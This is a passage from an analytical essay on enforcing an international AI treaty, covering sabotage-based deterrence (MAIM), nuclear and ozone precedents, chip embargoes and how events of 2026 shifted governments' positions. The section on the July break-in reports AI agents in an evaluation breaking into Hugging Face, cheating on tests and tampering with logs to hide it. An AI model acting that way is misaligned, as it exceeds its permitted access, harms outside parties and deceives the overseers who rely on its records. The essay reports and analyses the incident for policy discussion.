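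A state could leave the treaty only by giving 12 months' notice and, during that time, handing over or disabling its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It would remain a legitimate target afterwards if it worked towards superintelligence. These terms would prevent a state from escaping its obligations by withdrawing, as North Korea did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but a government that knows it can never leave with its chips will be more reluctant to join.

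### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists think threats could restrain the AI race even before there is a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang predict that a great power would disable a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain dominance or lose control of its AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A government might begin by secretly corrupting a training run, then launch open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. If each side knew the other could do this, neither would dare to rush to build superintelligence.

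MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction but works differently. A nuclear power deters an attack by being able to strike back afterwards. Tan argues that the loser of an AGI race couldn't strike back, because the winner would dominate it completely, so a rival has to act before the project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that MAIM is a threat to strike first, and add that it works even if the victim never learns who the saboteur was.

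In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND analyst Mazarr doubts that either side would carry out the threat. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would be too unreliable to justify a war. The result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are too big and hot to hide easily underground, and that security at most AI companies is lax.

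The war in the Gulf gave some support to each side of the argument. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. According to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026), Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power. An article republished by Georgia Tech calls this the first time a country deliberately attacked commercial data centres in wartime. Cheap weapons can therefore put a data centre out of action, but Iran was already at war, it damaged three sites rather than hundreds, and the Emirates have no nuclear weapons.

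RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* reports that the strikes also significantly disrupted financial and consumer services across the region. In Euronews' *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war* (2026), the researcher Vincent Boulanin says the attack was very likely unlawful, because civilian infrastructure is protected unless it supports military action. A state that bombed a cluster to stop a training run would face the same objection if the cluster also served banks and hospitals.

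Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses its project whether it stops for fear of sabotage or carries on and is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose that, relative to stopping, success is worth 60, failure is worth −10, and sabotage works 80% of the time. Trying is then worth 0.2 × 60 − 0.8 × 10 = 4. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the racing state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. That is true, but the protection would also make sabotage less likely to succeed.

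A treaty can also add sanctions for a violator whose project fails. If these lowered its payoff by another 20, the value of trying would fall to −12. But members would have less reason to impose the sanctions once sabotage had removed the danger.

Critics also complain that MAIM has no clear line that a state must not cross. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest fully automated AI research as the line, and argue that deterrence can tolerate some ambiguity. The United States, for example, has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the limit. But progress in a laboratory is harder to see than an attack on a power grid. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this difficulty is greater than MAIM's inventors admit. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, adds that automated research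 might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months or years.

A binding regime would help with both problems, because a training cap sets a clear limit and inspectors can show who exceeded it. States could then use sabotage to enforce an agreed rule. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a path to such agreements. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that this kind of deterrence is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects, which most states cannot do.

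Mazarr would rather have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make their infrastructure harder to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience. Resilience reduces the fear of a sudden attack but leaves treaty members with fewer ways to stop a violator. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects become immune to covert sabotage and cyberattack, missiles would be the only option left, and that this situation would be dangerously unstable.

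### Iraq, Iran and North Korea

States have used nearly every one of these penalties against nuclear programmes.

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor without losing a plane. The Security Council condemned the attack unanimously, but Israel faced few other consequences. Iraq then put far more people and money into a secret enrichment programme, and the programme's size became clear only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Inspectors dismantled it while Iraq was under sanctions that did great harm to ordinary Iraqis.

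Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq as a precedent for Protective Actions, but it also shows what can happen when force ends inspections. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days that December because it had obstructed the inspectors, who left just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years. Without them, suspicion grew, and in 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons programmes that no longer existed. Nearly 4,500 American soldiers and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died.

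Sanctions achieved more in Iran, though slowly. The Security Council first imposed them in 2006, and a European embargo in 2012 helped cut Iran's oil exports by about half. In 2015 Iran agreed to limits that lengthened the time it needed to make enough material for a bomb from a few months to about a year. Sabotage had delayed Iran less. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran went back to enriching uranium far beyond the agreed limits.

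In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the bombing destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants then known to inspectors, but Iran has not let the inspectors return to any bombed site or visit another plant it declared at Isfahan. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that nuclear sites were hit again in the war that began in February 2026.

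Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the country was under threat of attack, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Days later, Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026) quoted the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, as saying the agency did not know where Iran's nuclear material was. The bombing did far more damage than Stuxnet, but the attackers now know less about what is left.

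North Korea had a better deterrent. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing its reactor at Yongbyon, but American commanders estimated that a war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean soldiers in the first three months. The United States negotiated a freeze instead, which collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Sanctions became so strict that China's imports from North Korea fell by nearly 90% in 2018, yet North Korea now has an estimated 50 warheads. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

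| Case | What those who acted paid | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | A unanimous condemnation | One reactor destroyed, and a larger secret programme |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Two wars and years of sanctions | The programme dismantled by the mid-1990s |
| Iran, sanctions, 2006–2015 | Lost trade and dearer oil | Verified limits, until the United States left |
| Iran, force, 2025–2026 | Two wars | Enrichment plants destroyed, but no inspections |
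| North Korea | Lost trade and fuel aid | Years of delay, but no lasting limits |

MIRI calls North Korea and Iran good examples of how the world can deal with countries that seek forbidden technology. Both cases illustrate the available tools, but North Korea has nuclear weapons and Iran's limits lasted only a few years. Sanctions would also have less time to work against an AI violator, which could train several generations of models in two years if it had enough chips. Iran was under sanctions for nine years before the agreement that limited its program.

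Enforcement is easier for AI than for nuclear programs in one respect. Iran can build its own centrifuges, but hardly any country can make advanced chips without foreign equipment. Destroying a violator's chips could therefore set it back for longer than destroying centrifuges would, if a chip ban stopped the violator from replacing them.

### If the United States or China cheats

The milder penalties work badly against the two pivotal states. The draft requires the council's consensus for a challenge inspection, so either state could block a search of its own territory. The chip suppliers are unlikely to cut off the United States, and China has long prepared for losing access. In April 2025 the two states imposed tariffs of more than 100% on each other, which came close to ending their trade. They reduced them within about five weeks, so either state seems unlikely to keep up sanctions of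 that size for years over a disputed training run.

A strike would be far more dangerous than one on Iran. If a nuclear war is as bad as an AI catastrophe, its harm is also 1,000, and a strike is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by more percentage points than it raises the chance of nuclear war. A 10% chance of nuclear war has an expected harm of 100, more than three times the harm of the violation.

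Fear of a rival's dominance could change this result. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses "trampling" for the possibility that the United States would use an AI advantage to threaten another country's survival. Suppose that a violation adds three points of risk and also has a 40% chance of reducing China's security by 200. China's expected loss is then 30 + 80 = 110, and a strike that stopped the violation would be worthwhile. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines when states would go to war over such fears. RAND research quoted in the newsletter Import AI finds that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect these to come quickly and last.

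In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons, because the rival could use decoys, move its weapons and keep its systems offline. If so, China would lose less from an American breakout than its leaders feared. But Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a false belief in American dominance could still lead to war.

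Delaney has put numbers on a Chinese attempt to stop the United States without a treaty:

- a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless
- a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack
- a 60% chance that the United States would then back down

The product is about 25%. These figures are one analyst's guesses, and a treaty would change them. A clear cap and inspectors' evidence might make China more willing to act, and an American president who had signed the cap would find it easier to back down.

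The easiest penalty for either state to carry out is to stop complying too, as the United States did with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 and, after years of complaints, left the treaty in 2019. The threat to leave is credible because no state wants to be the only one complying, but leaving can take away at most what the regime is worth to the violator. In the earlier example, that was 15 for an evenly placed, alarmed government, or 31 with better detection. A state that expected to gain more than this from a head start would cheat, and the danger would rise for everyone when the other side resumed training.

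### Who would accept these risks

The clearest support for force comes from people who want a halt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in *Time* in March 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike, and to take some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Scher and colleagues are more restrained but expect leaders who understand the danger to accept limited military action. Hendrycks and Khoja would accept sabotage, and strikes as a last resort.

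Governments have promised much less. The Call for Control, the Paris Declaration and the autumn agreements between Trump and Xi include no penalties, and the American bill to ban superintelligence provides only export controls against other countries. The United States has not even worked out how it would respond to attacks on its own AI industry. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls this a significant gap and suggests that Washington commit in advance to sanctions and diplomatic consequences.

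The United States has bombed Iran's nuclear sites, so it will use force over a dangerous technology when the target is weak and officials already agree on the danger. Neither condition would hold for a Chinese training run in 2026. China officially opposes sanctions that the Security Council has not authorised. If it kept to that position, the United States and China could each veto any sanctions against itself.

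## Payments, trade penalties and treaty rules that bring in reluctant states

Members have the means to punish only a few states, so a regime needs most governments to join because they want to. Many would rather free-ride, leaving the work to others, because they would enjoy the lower risk whether or not they joined. In the units of the earlier examples, a non-pivotal state that would forgo gains of 40 and give up 5 for inspection saves 45 by staying out, so membership has to offer it something else worth more than 45.

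Most governments would save much less, since they have no frontier programme to give up. The hard cases are rich states that could start one once the leaders stop, such as France, South Korea or the United Arab Emirates.

### Why voluntary treaties tend to be small or weak

No authority above governments can enforce a treaty the way a court enforces a contract. The economist Scott Barrett concludes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying and complying than by leaving or cheating.

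A treaty is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Few demanding treaties pass this test. Suppose each of 20 countries can take a precaution that costs it 10 and is worth 4 to every country, including itself. No country would act alone. If all 20 acted, each would be 70 better off (20 × 4 − 10). But the only stable treaty has three members, who gain 2 each (3 × 4 − 10). If one left, the other two would lose by carrying on, so they would stop, and the country that left would lose its gain of 2. A fourth country has no reason to join, because it already gains 12 without taking the precaution and would gain only 6 as a member (4 × 4 − 10). Across all 20 countries, the treaty produces total gains of 210, out of a possible 1,400.

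*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) introduced this line of reasoning, which predicts, in VoxEU's summary, that treaties are either broad but shallow or deep but narrow. The more a treaty requires of its members, the more each can gain by leaving, and the harsher the response needed to deter them. A harsh response usually hurts the members who carry it out, so nobody believes they will do it. Negotiators can then keep everyone in only by asking for little. The Call for Control fits the prediction well, since 20 countries signed it and it obliges none of them to do anything.

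The prediction is less gloomy for AI than for climate change. Every country's emissions add to warming, but very few countries can train a frontier model, so a deep treaty between the United States and China would at first remove most of the danger. Barrett also finds that two parties can enforce a deal by threatening to retaliate, while a larger group may prefer to renegotiate with a member that cheats. A narrow, deep treaty would therefore be a good start. But if the next country could catch up in a couple of years, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the United States and China would have only about that long to bring in other countries.

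### How the Montreal Protocol became both broad and deep

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 avoided Barrett's trade-off. It led to the end of nearly all production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, and every member of the United Nations has joined it.

The American company DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity, resisted regulation for a decade before supporting it. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, attribute this change largely to profit. In the 1970s the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans and European governments did not, so American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market and were left with too many factories. DuPont had identified substitutes, but they were expensive, and customers would not buy them while CFCs were on sale.

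In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont's staff came to expect strict American rules unless the industry acted, and in September 1986 the company announced its support for international limits on CFCs. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs, few rivals could make them, and an international rule would also bind European producers. DuPont still denied that the science justified immediate cuts. It backed the 1987 treaty, which required a 50% cut by the end of the century, because the likely alternative was a stricter American law.

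DuPont went further in March 1988, calling for a complete phase-out of CFCs after a scientific panel found that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. A month earlier, three senators had challenged the company to keep its 1970s promise to stop making CFCs if they proved dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. DuPont was giving up its lead in a market worth $2.7 billion a year, but the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that it also led in developing substitutes.

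Some in the White House supported the treaty for a different reason. President Reagan's economists found that doing nothing would cost far more than a ban would cost industry. The National Security Archive (2024) reports that their analysis helped the treaty's supporters prevail over Reagan's more conservative advisers.

Other countries joined partly because staying out would have hurt their trade. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, the official text of the trade rules, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. The import ban later covered products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators. South Korea had been expanding its CFC production, but it joined in 1992, partly to protect its exports. Members never had to impose the ban. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that the threat worked because members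 would have gained by carrying it out. Without the ban, production would have moved to countries outside the treaty, and members would have paid for cuts that did little good.

Poorer countries also wanted money. Rich countries used more than 80% of CFCs, and China and India joined only after members had agreed in 1990 to create a Multilateral Fund. The fund pays developing countries' extra costs of complying. The treaty also gave them ten more years to phase out CFCs. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that the fund had paid out $3.9 billion by 2025 and has helped 144 countries, and that developing countries have completely phased out CFCs. The fund continues because the treaty now covers other chemicals. In November 2026 members approved another $695 million for 2027 to 2029, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de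 dólares* (2026).

The fund would probably have achieved little without the trade threat. Barrett argues that payments alone hardly change how much cooperation a treaty can sustain, because every donor would rather let the others pay. But the payments made it fair to threaten poor countries that had done little to cause the problem.

DuPont's role in the Montreal Protocol would be the hardest part to repeat for AI. The company could earn more from substitutes than from CFCs, whereas a developer barred from training a better model has nothing more profitable to sell instead. DuPont also feared a strict national law. If Congress passes one in 2027 that does not bind Chinese companies, American AI developers will have a similar reason to want a treaty that does.

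### Chips, AI services and money

Restricting trade in AI chips could help bring states into an AI treaty, as restricting trade in CFCs did for the Montreal Protocol. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would check each country's rules on frontier training, including risk assessments before large runs and audits of data centres. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would forbid exports of the most advanced chips to any state whose rules the agency had not certified. Governments would start with a register that gives each chip a unique number, then add random audits, and later build security features into the chips. Belfield's agreement would demand less of importing states than MIRI's draft does, because they would have to regulate large training runs but not give them up.

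AI chips are easier to withhold than nuclear equipment. Belfield notes that each of the civilian goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Members would also have a reason to carry out a threat to withhold chips, as countries did with CFCs. If members limited their own training but sold chips to everyone, training would move to states outside the regime.

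Belfield assumed in 2024 that frontier runs would keep growing, perhaps to 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, and conceded that the case for a chip embargo is much weaker if better algorithms reduce the need for chips. Anthropic has since disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, so an outsider could do more damage with a modest stock of chips than Belfield expected. But countries also want chips to run models for their businesses, hospitals and armed forces, so the embargo would remain a strong reason to join even if it no longer prevented every dangerous run.

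Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, warn that tying trade to a shared goal creates, at best, a coordination game, in which each country wants to join only if enough others do. For chips, a few members could be enough. If the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands belonged, a country outside the agreement would have almost nowhere else to buy the best chips.

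Access to AI services is a weaker attraction. Belfield's agency would share the benefits of AI as well as inspect, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency promotes civilian nuclear technology. But anyone can download an open-weight model, and most people can buy access to the others, so a government will not sign a treaty for access it already has. Members could instead offer reluctant states free time in their data centres, or a guarantee that no government would cut off their access to models, as the US government did to foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026. Members would find it much harder to deny outsiders a model that diagnoses cancer, and they probably should not try to do so.

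Money would matter most to poor states. A fund could pay for chip registers, trained officials and computing time, and it would not need to be large if it covered only the cost of complying. The Multilateral Fund's total spending since 1991 would not cover the chips for two of the frontier runs priced earlier at $2.2 billion each. But African governments want much more than compliance costs. In Kigali in 2025, they proposed a $60 billion AI fund, nearly 12 times what donors have ever pledged to the Multilateral Fund.

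The illustrative numbers in the table show how these offers might add up. A chip embargo reduces what the rich state saves by staying out, because the state could hardly train a frontier model without new chips.

| State | Saved by staying out | Value of AI services | Value of chips | Payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, with no frontier programme | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | Joins |
| Rich, if outsiders can buy chips | 45 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Stays out |
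| Rich, if only members can buy chips | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 | Joins |
| Able to make its own advanced chips | 45 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Stays out |

Reserved chips would work best as an incentive for the Gulf states, India and most of Europe. They would do little to persuade the United States, which controls much of the supply, and they would become a weaker incentive for China each year as its own chips improve.

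These offers will sway states only as far as states trust them to be kept. The United States has repeatedly changed its policy on chip exports, so the treaty should guarantee chips to members in good standing as well as deny them to others. Taiwan cannot join a UN treaty as an ordinary state, but the drafters could copy a Montreal Protocol rule that lets members trade with a non-member if they find that it complies fully and it has submitted its data.

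### The resentment behind the nuclear bargain

Belfield calls the chip agreement a Non-Proliferation Treaty for AI. The nuclear treaty is a good model for attracting wide membership, since some 190 states belong and only four nuclear-armed states, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, are outside it today. It is a worse model for fairness, because the five members allowed to keep their weapons promised to negotiate on disarmament but set no date for it.

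At first the members without nuclear weapons had some leverage, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty was set to run for only 25 years. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely, in return for promises that included a ban on nuclear tests, which has still not taken effect. The nuclear powers have scrapped most of the warheads that existed in the 1980s but still have about 12,000. In 2017 more than 120 governments, tired of waiting, adopted a separate treaty that bans the weapons outright.

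The resentment has made the Non-Proliferation Treaty harder to strengthen, though it has not destroyed it. After inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme, the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up an additional protocol in 1997 that gives them wider access. Brazil has refused to sign it, arguing that the nuclear powers should first make progress on disarmament. AI changes so quickly that a regime governing it would need to update its inspections much more often, and a member with a grievance could refuse each update.

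The Montreal Protocol also treated countries unequally, but it gave the weaker members easier terms, and only until they had to meet the same limit as everyone else. An AI treaty that froze the American lead would copy the nuclear bargain, whereas an equal training cap would be closer to Montreal. Even with an equal cap, the leaders would start with better models and most of the chips. They could reduce resentment by promising other members a fixed amount of computing power by a fixed date, which is much easier to check than a promise to negotiate.

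The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to phase out CFCs, which slowed the ozone layer's recovery. An AI treaty could not safely give poorer members the same delay in obeying its training cap, because a single training run could cause a catastrophe. It could reasonably give them extra time to set up a regulator or register old chips.

### Minimum membership and gradual limits

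A treaty can reassure early signers by taking effect only when enough others have ratified it. The *Montreal Protocol* (1987) required ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. A government could therefore ratify without fear of being bound while its main competitors were not.

The same two-thirds rule would not work for AI. If the threshold were two thirds of the compute added since 2022, the treaty could not take effect without the United States, which has 72%, but it could without China, because all other countries together have about 90%. The drafters would do better to require that both countries join before the treaty takes effect, along with the main chip suppliers if the regime relied on an embargo.

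Naming more states than necessary in the rule for when a treaty takes effect gives each of them a veto. The nuclear test ban cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and several still have not. A threshold that names no states can also give holdouts leverage. After the United States abandoned the Kyoto climate protocol, the remaining members could reach the required share of emissions only if nearly all the other large emitters ratified. Barrett recounts that Canada and Japan demanded and got generous credit for their forests. A minimum-membership rule therefore suits the pivotal states, which fear being the only one to comply, but it does little to persuade a small state that would rather stay out.

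A treaty that tightens its limits gradually can bring in governments that would have rejected the final limits at the start. Falkner (2005) calls the 1987 ozone agreement partial and in many ways unsatisfactory, and credits later revisions with making it work. Members can tighten existing limits for everyone by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the rich and the developing countries. If they add a new chemical, a country that does not accept the limit on it counts as a non-member for trade in that chemical.

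An AI treaty could begin with chip registration and shared testing, and later add a cap. A state that refused the cap would keep the chips it had but lose the right to buy the next generation. This might work well on India or the Gulf states. But neither the United States nor China would let other countries vote to lower its cap, so they would have to agree on the schedule in advance. Companies and officials would then have several years to lobby for delay before the strict limits began.

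### Exit rules and time limits

Barrett points out that a state has to comply with a treaty only while it is a party to it. Easy exit makes signing less daunting, but it also limits how much the treaty can require.

| Treaty or proposal | Minimum or initial term | Notice to leave | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Until the end of 1936 | Two years | Japan, which ended the treaty for everyone |
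| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, later made indefinite | Three months | North Korea |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Four years | One year | Nobody |
| Paris climate agreement, 2015 | Three years | One year | The United States, twice |
| MIRI's draft AI treaty, 2025 | None | 12 months, after giving up large clusters | Not in force |
| Finke's AI proposal, 2026 | Five years | Four months, in extraordinary circumstances | Not in force |

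*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines when an agreement to cap training compute should loosen or end. Under its proposal, a new organisation would spend the treaty's five-year term working out what conditions would make further development safe, including protection against runaway AI, misuse and social upheaval. If members could not agree on those conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it lapse.

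Finke set the notice period for leaving the treaty at four months because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build. If an outsider began building one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead. But four months is short if a member gives notice because it wants to race. That member could have its chips and data ready on the day it left and finish a run of 10^26 FLOP about 100 days later. Finke would drop the exit clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

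A time limit can win support by capping what a government gives up. The alarmed leader in the earlier table would lose 95 by joining and gain 80, so it refuses. If a five-year term cut the gains it forgoes from 70 to 45, its total loss would be 70 and it would join. But if the race then resumed with the same dangers, the benefit of joining might fall to 60, and the leader would still refuse. The limit helps only if researchers and governments use the time to make later development safer.

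Finke warns that developers who expected the treaty to lapse would spend its last years preparing to speed up, and that lobbyists would concentrate on the vote to renew it. Members would also have less reason to comply as the end date approached, since they could lose only the remaining months of cooperation by cheating. Better algorithms would make the restart after the treaty more abrupt. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a training run of 10^26 FLOP after five years would produce a model as good as one that takes about 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP today (3^5 ≈ 243).

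The Kyoto Protocol shows how short target periods can weaken penalties. A country that missed its target for 2008 to 2012 was supposed to make up the excess, plus another 30% of it, in the next period. But the next target required the country's agreement, so it could insist on a generous one and escape the penalty. Canada's emissions were 30% above its target in 2005, and in 2011 it announced it would leave the protocol.

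Barrett thinks five-year limits are far too short for climate policy, because a coal plant lasts 40 or 50 years. That objection is weaker for AI, because chips become outdated within a few years, so a five-year cap would affect every cluster companies planned to build. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* finds that broad, shallow and short-lived agreements can leave every country better off than narrow, deep and lasting ones. But it models a benefit that accumulates over time, such as cuts in emissions, whereas a few years of restraint on AI would achieve little if the first training run after the treaty lapsed caused a catastrophe.

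Time limits would appeal most to governments that doubt the danger and to investors who could tolerate a delay but not a permanent ban. China would accept a five-year freeze of the American lead more readily than an indefinite one, though it would still prefer an equal ceiling. Campaigners who want a halt until scientists know how to control superintelligence would object, since five years may not be enough.

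The rule for renewal may matter more than the length of the term. Finke proposes that the cap lapse unless all members agree to extend it, which would let the least worried member end it. If the cap instead continued until all members agreed to lift it, the most worried member could keep it in place. Sceptical governments would then be much less willing to sign, because they could not be sure the cap would ever end.

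## How accidents and changes in the race shift positions

Every term in the inequality for joining a regime depends on what a government believes, so events can change whether it joins. New evidence of danger raises Δp, the cut in risk the government expects from the regime. A change in who leads the race alters G, the gains it would forgo by joining. So does an economic shock, because a country gives up less by limiting an industry that is losing money.

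The same evidence can persuade one government to join but not another. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger is as great as the alarmed government in the earlier example believes, and a 50% chance that there is no danger. Its benefit from joining is 40, so it refuses if joining costs 49. Then an accident happens that is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The government should now put the chance of danger at 75%, which raises its benefit to 60, so it joins. A government that started at 1% should move only to about 3%, which raises its benefit from 0.8 to 2.4, so it still refuses.

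The events of 2026 are a rough test of how accidents and changes in the race shift positions. If someone takes a position after an event, the timing is only weak evidence that the event caused it. The evidence is stronger if they held a different view beforehand and named the event as a reason for changing it.

### The July break-in

In July, OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents through a cybersecurity evaluation. Chris Painter, the president of METR, described the incident to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Roughly 1,200 agents joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face. They had found ways to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to hide this, partly by interfering with logs. The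 break-in is good evidence that one leading company could not control its agents, but weaker evidence that a future model could cause a catastrophe, because that would require much greater abilities.

Amodei's change of position is the clearest, since he named the attack as one of his reasons for wanting a slower pace. But Anthropic had already argued in June that the world would benefit from being able to slow down, so the attack probably strengthened a change already under way. OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated such incidents, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. But OpenAI's restraint did not last long, and on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

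Congress reacted slowly. OpenAI disclosed the attack in July, but Senator Hawley did not open an investigation until 10 September. The same day, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models. Hawley had proposed compulsory testing a year earlier, so the break-in gave him a strong example to support a position he already held. At the hearing he argued that developers should pay for damage their systems cause. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November.

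The Trump administration's position abroad did not change. On 25 June, before the break-in, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September the White House was still asking the G20 not to create new bodies to govern AI. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on that month is the diplomatic step most likely to have resulted from the break-in, because it is meant for such events. But the timing only suggests a link, since both governments were already worried about AI-driven hacking.

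### The September resignation

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Researchers had left with similar warnings before, but this time two senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic publicly supported him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

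Hawley and Van Hollen sent their letters to OpenAI two or three days after Coxon's post. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) suggests that lawmakers were responding to the resignation as well as the break-in. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) adds that Hawley used recent warnings about existential risk to support the inquiry. The resignation helps explain why senators acted in September rather than July. Bernie Sanders announced his bill to ban superintelligence in the same week, but such a bill usually takes more than a few days to prepare.

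Amodei's essay was published on 12 September, four or five days after the resignation. It set out a detailed plan and gave other reasons for it, so Coxon may have affected the essay's timing more than its content. Musk and Altman endorsed the essay within hours, which makes it the most direct cause of their statements. The next day Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for action to slow AI development and cited the company heads, according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, wanted "some guardrails" and a meeting with the industry, but did not want to lose America's edge over China.

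Trump rejected a slowdown. His ally David Sacks and others in Silicon Valley said Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that Republicans see as hostile to the industry. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that Coxon said he acted on his own. Officials who believe Sacks's claim would expect such a warning whether or not the danger was real, so it gives them no evidence of danger. Incidents that outsiders can investigate are harder to dismiss this way.

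By 25 September, Gold (2026) was arguing in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's position contrasted even with Xi's. Four days later, the administration brought companies together to sign its accord of voluntary promises, a small concession that resembles the meeting Johnson had asked for. Public opinion barely changed, with nearly the same share of Americans thinking AI was advancing too fast in late September as in February.

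The Senate hearing shows why greater alarm did not produce more support for a slowdown. Senators had learned a good deal about the danger of AI from the break-in, but nothing about what China would do. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, worried that slower development would put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not impose similar limits. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Only Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, questioned this, doubting that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let rogue agents loose in its economy. Gallego has a point about the agents, but a government can control how its citizens use AI and still train larger models.

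### The November warnings

On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share listing, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Five days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

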